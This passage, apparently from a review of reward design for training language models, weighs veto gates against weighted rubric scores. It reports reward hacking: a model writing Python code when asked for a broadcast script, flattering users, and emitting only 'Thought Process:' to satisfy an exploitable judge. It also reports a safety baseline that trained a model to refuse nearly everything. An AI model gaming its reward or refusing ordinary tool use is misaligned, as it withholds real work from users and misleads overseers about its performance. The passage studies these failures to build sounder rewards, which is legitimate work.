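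The best direct test of a veto against a weight comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. During training, their method compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer and looks for signs that the model is exploiting the rubric. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric asked only for "a script", and the model wrote Python code. The method then added a check that the script was a broadcast script and not a program. If $r$ is the share of all criteria met and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer passes added check $j$, the reward is

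$$R = r \cdot \prod_j c_j$$

so one failed check reduces it to zero. In a version without the veto, each added check counted only as one more item in the average. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version with the veto did better on every benchmark, with 82.9 against 80.8 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, and 5.3 against 3.4 on Arena-Hard. The gains are modest, but they support the argument that a model can make up for a failed check elsewhere unless failing it costs everything.

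In the same study, the veto's benefit depended on correct checks. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the method's decisions about whether and how to repair the rubric when it had a reference answer, and with 67.1% when it didn't. The model trained without references scored 77.4 on InfoBench, compared with 81.2 when trained with the original rubric and no added checks. It still did better on Arena-Hard, so bad vetoes didn't make the model worse on both benchmarks, but they could cancel the benefit.

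Li and colleagues list *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) among the earlier uses of a veto-style reward. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues wrote "defense rubrics" against tricks they had seen during training, such as flattering the user, and their model improved by an average of 5.21% across eight open-ended benchmarks. In an outside comparison, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that the model did better than the one it was trained from on several open-ended tests but worse at following precise instructions. Neither result isolates the veto's effect. *V-Rubrics* (2026) takes a similar approach to questions about images, giving weighted partial credit for positive criteria but canceling both that credit and the credit for the final answer when a "pitfall" is confirmed.

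Other designs limit how far a failure spreads. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three scores, so a well-supported answer that omits the required content earns nothing on that criterion but keeps its points elsewhere. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) models how criteria depend on each other. If an answer about methotrexate gets the weekly schedule wrong, it might lose credit for its advice on a missed dose but keep credit for its storage advice. This is more precise than a gate, but someone has to specify the dependencies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) drops criteria at random during training, mainly to stop the model from fitting its answers to one judge. It keeps the weighted sum, so an answer can still make up for a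 missed emergency with other points.

### The case for weights

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early proposal for training on rubrics, argues that weights ensure that factual correctness outweighs style. A large enough weight can do this, but the assigned weight may not have the intended effect. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the average gap between the judge's scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. Suppose the schedule has a weight of 5 and layout a weight of 2. If the judge's scores differ by 0.3 on average between right and wrong schedules, and by 0.9 between good and bad layout, the effective weights are 1.5 and 1.8, so layout counts for more.

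The same study also supports graded scores. With a Mistral model as judge, summing its continuous scores ranked all the answers correctly in 75.3% of groups. Reducing each score to pass or fail lowered this to 31.4%, largely because many answers then tied. A gate discards information in the same way, because it can't distinguish an answer that narrowly fails from one that fails badly.

Ties are a particular problem with GRPO. If 5% of a model's answers pass all the gates, there is a 66% chance that eight answers to one question all score zero, which leaves no differences to learn from. ProRubric's single-group version gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of its groups of answers.

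Simple pass/fail rewards can also encourage a model to refuse everything. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools safely. One baseline gave full reward for a harmful request only if the model finished its reply, refused and called no tools. Harmful requests made up 2,000 of the 2,353 training cases, so a model that always did this would get full reward on 85% of the training cases. One of the three models trained this way scored 0.0% on a test of ordinary tool use, but 71.0% when trained on the same data with graded scores on four dimensions. In the graded design, breaking a strict rule lowers the score only on the relevant dimension. The comparison isn't a clean test of gates, because the baseline also checked far fewer things.

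A veto can give rejected outputs different scores, as in the earlier encoding that puts every failing output below every passing one. The model could then still learn from a group in which every answer failed, but it would be learning to improve the layout of answers with the wrong dose. Narrowing the range of scores for failing answers wouldn't prevent this, because GRPO rescales scores within each group, which enlarges small differences.

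### Which criteria suit a gate

A gate is justified when failing the criterion makes the output useless or dangerous, however good the rest is. The weekly methotrexate schedule qualifies, as does a requirement that code runs, or that an answer has a particular format if another program has to read it. A required function name qualifies only if the task states it. Headings don't qualify, and neither do criteria such as completeness, where falling slightly short makes the output only slightly worse.

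The check also has to avoid both false passes and false failures, and judges often miss omissions. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%, so a gate using either judge would have passed most of these answers. Having the judge extract the stated schedule and a program compare it with "once a week" is safer than asking the judge whether the dosing advice is adequate. Yu and colleagues check their verifiable criteria this way and hide the correct value from the model doing the extraction.

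A gate that a model can exploit is worse than one that makes random mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers with a typical reasoning opener. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Under a weighted sum, a trick that meets one criterion earns only that criterion's points. If it also gets past the only gate, nothing else will stop a bad answer from scoring well.

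When it is important to avoid false rejections, a designer can require two checkers to agree before a veto takes effect. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs and their errors are independent, both do so only 0.25% of the time. Ten such gates then reject about 2.5% of sound outputs, compared with 40% for ten gates with one checker each. But more real failures get through, because two checkers that each catch 90% of wrong doses will agree on only 81% of them. The checkers also need to be of different kinds, because language models make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

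This favours a small number of gates, each for a failure that nothing else can excuse, with a weighted or overall score for the outputs that pass. In the methotrexate rubric, the schedule would be a gate and layout would keep a small weight. It is harder to decide whether the overdose advice should be a gate. Leaving it out could lead to a death, but a patient who follows the correct schedule may never need it, and a gate would reject an otherwise sound answer about how to take the tablets.
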